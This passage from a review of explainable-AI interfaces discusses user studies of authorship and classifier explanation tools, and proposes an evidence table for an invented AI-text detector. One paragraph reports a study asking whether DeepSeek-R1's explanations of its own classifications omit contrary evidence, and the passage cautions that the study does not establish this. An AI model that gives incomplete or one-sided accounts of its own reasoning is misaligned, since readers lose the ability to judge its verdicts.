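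In *IXAM*, Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested an interactive tool for authorship with three graduate students. The tool draws a map that places writers close together if a neural network rates them as similar. Users zoom in on a group, get a list of stylistic features its members share, and highlight those features in the disputed texts. Each student used the tool in five cases and ready-made descriptions of style in another five to judge whether the network had picked the right author.

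Average accuracy was 87 percent with both. When the network was wrong, the students' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.3 with the ready-made descriptions and 3.2 with the tool. A good explanation should lower confidence in such cases, but each student saw only two wrong predictions per system and always used the tool second. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's explanations may not be faithful to the network. The map reduces many dimensions to two, and the features are those that neighboring writers share, which the network may not have used.

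Another approach is to let people ask questions. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a dialogue system that answers typed questions about a language classifier, including requests for important words or similar examples. In a user study, people predicted the classifier's output more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. Of the tools described here for exploring a model, only InterroLang was tested for simulatability.

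### Time, overload and written summaries

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested several explanations of an algorithm for university admissions. People understood the algorithm better when they could change an applicant's details and watch the result, but they also took longer, and their trust in the algorithm did not change. The data was a table of facts about applicants, and editing an essay is probably slower than moving a few controls.

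More information does not always slow people down, though. In the experiment with puzzling words, only the group that had just the full reviews took significantly longer over all the questions than the group without tools, and no tool had a measurable effect on how demanding people found the task. The time people need seems to depend on how much they have to read before they find the relevant part. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that visible weights could distract people from an obvious error, which is a reason to keep details hidden until the reader asks for them.

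A written summary may leave out evidence against the verdict, though it seems like an easy way to avoid overload. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) compared the language model DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its own classifications with the word contributions in a separate linear classifier. DeepSeek's explanations mentioned more of the words with supporting contributions and fewer of those with opposing contributions when its classification was right, but many more of the opposing words when it was wrong.

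Patil calculated the contributions for the class that the linear classifier predicted, which may differ from DeepSeek's answer. If DeepSeek is wrong and the linear classifier is right, the words that count against the linear classifier's answer may be the same words that support DeepSeek's. An explanation that mentioned only evidence for DeepSeek's answer would then appear to include contrary evidence. The study therefore does not establish that language models omit contrary evidence when they are right and mention it when they are wrong. It is a reason to check summaries for omissions, but it does not show how common omissions are.

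A program can do that check when a classifier's contributions are known. The *NOTAI.AI* website gives a language model the strongest contributions on each side and asks for a short explanation. In 500 tests, the explanations covered 98.4 percent of the supplied evidence on average and never reversed the direction of a feature. Two other language models judged 98.6 and 94.5 percent of the explanations faithful to that evidence, though they agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ones were unfaithful. None of these checks can detect evidence that truncation removed before the language model wrote the explanation.

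### The running example redrawn

The invented detector gives the essay a probability of 0.18 of being AI-written. A top-five list shows only signs of AI. To replace it, suppose that 35 of the sixty small features concern informal punctuation and the other 25 concern contractions and short sentences. The display could then look like this:

**Verdict: human (18 percent probability of AI)**

| Evidence | Contribution | Running total |
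|---|---|---|
| Starting score, the same for every essay | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Five strong signs of AI | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| 35 small signs of human writing: informal punctuation | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| 25 small signs of human writing: contractions and short sentences | −1.5 | −1.5 |

*A total above zero means "AI". Many small signs of human writing outweighed five strong signs of AI. No single feature decided the verdict.*

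The running total shows the student that the strong signs alone would have led to "AI" and shows which evidence changed the result. The interface should also note that contributions are measured from zero, so every sign in the table occurs in her essay. Selecting a row opens the individual features, highlights them in the text, and shows how often each occurs in human-written and AI-written essays. If she edits the essay, the program reruns the whole detector instead of subtracting contributions.

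This layout has four rows, one fewer than the top-five list, and the rows add up to the score that decided the verdict. However, nobody has tested it on readers, and the groups help only if their names are accurate.
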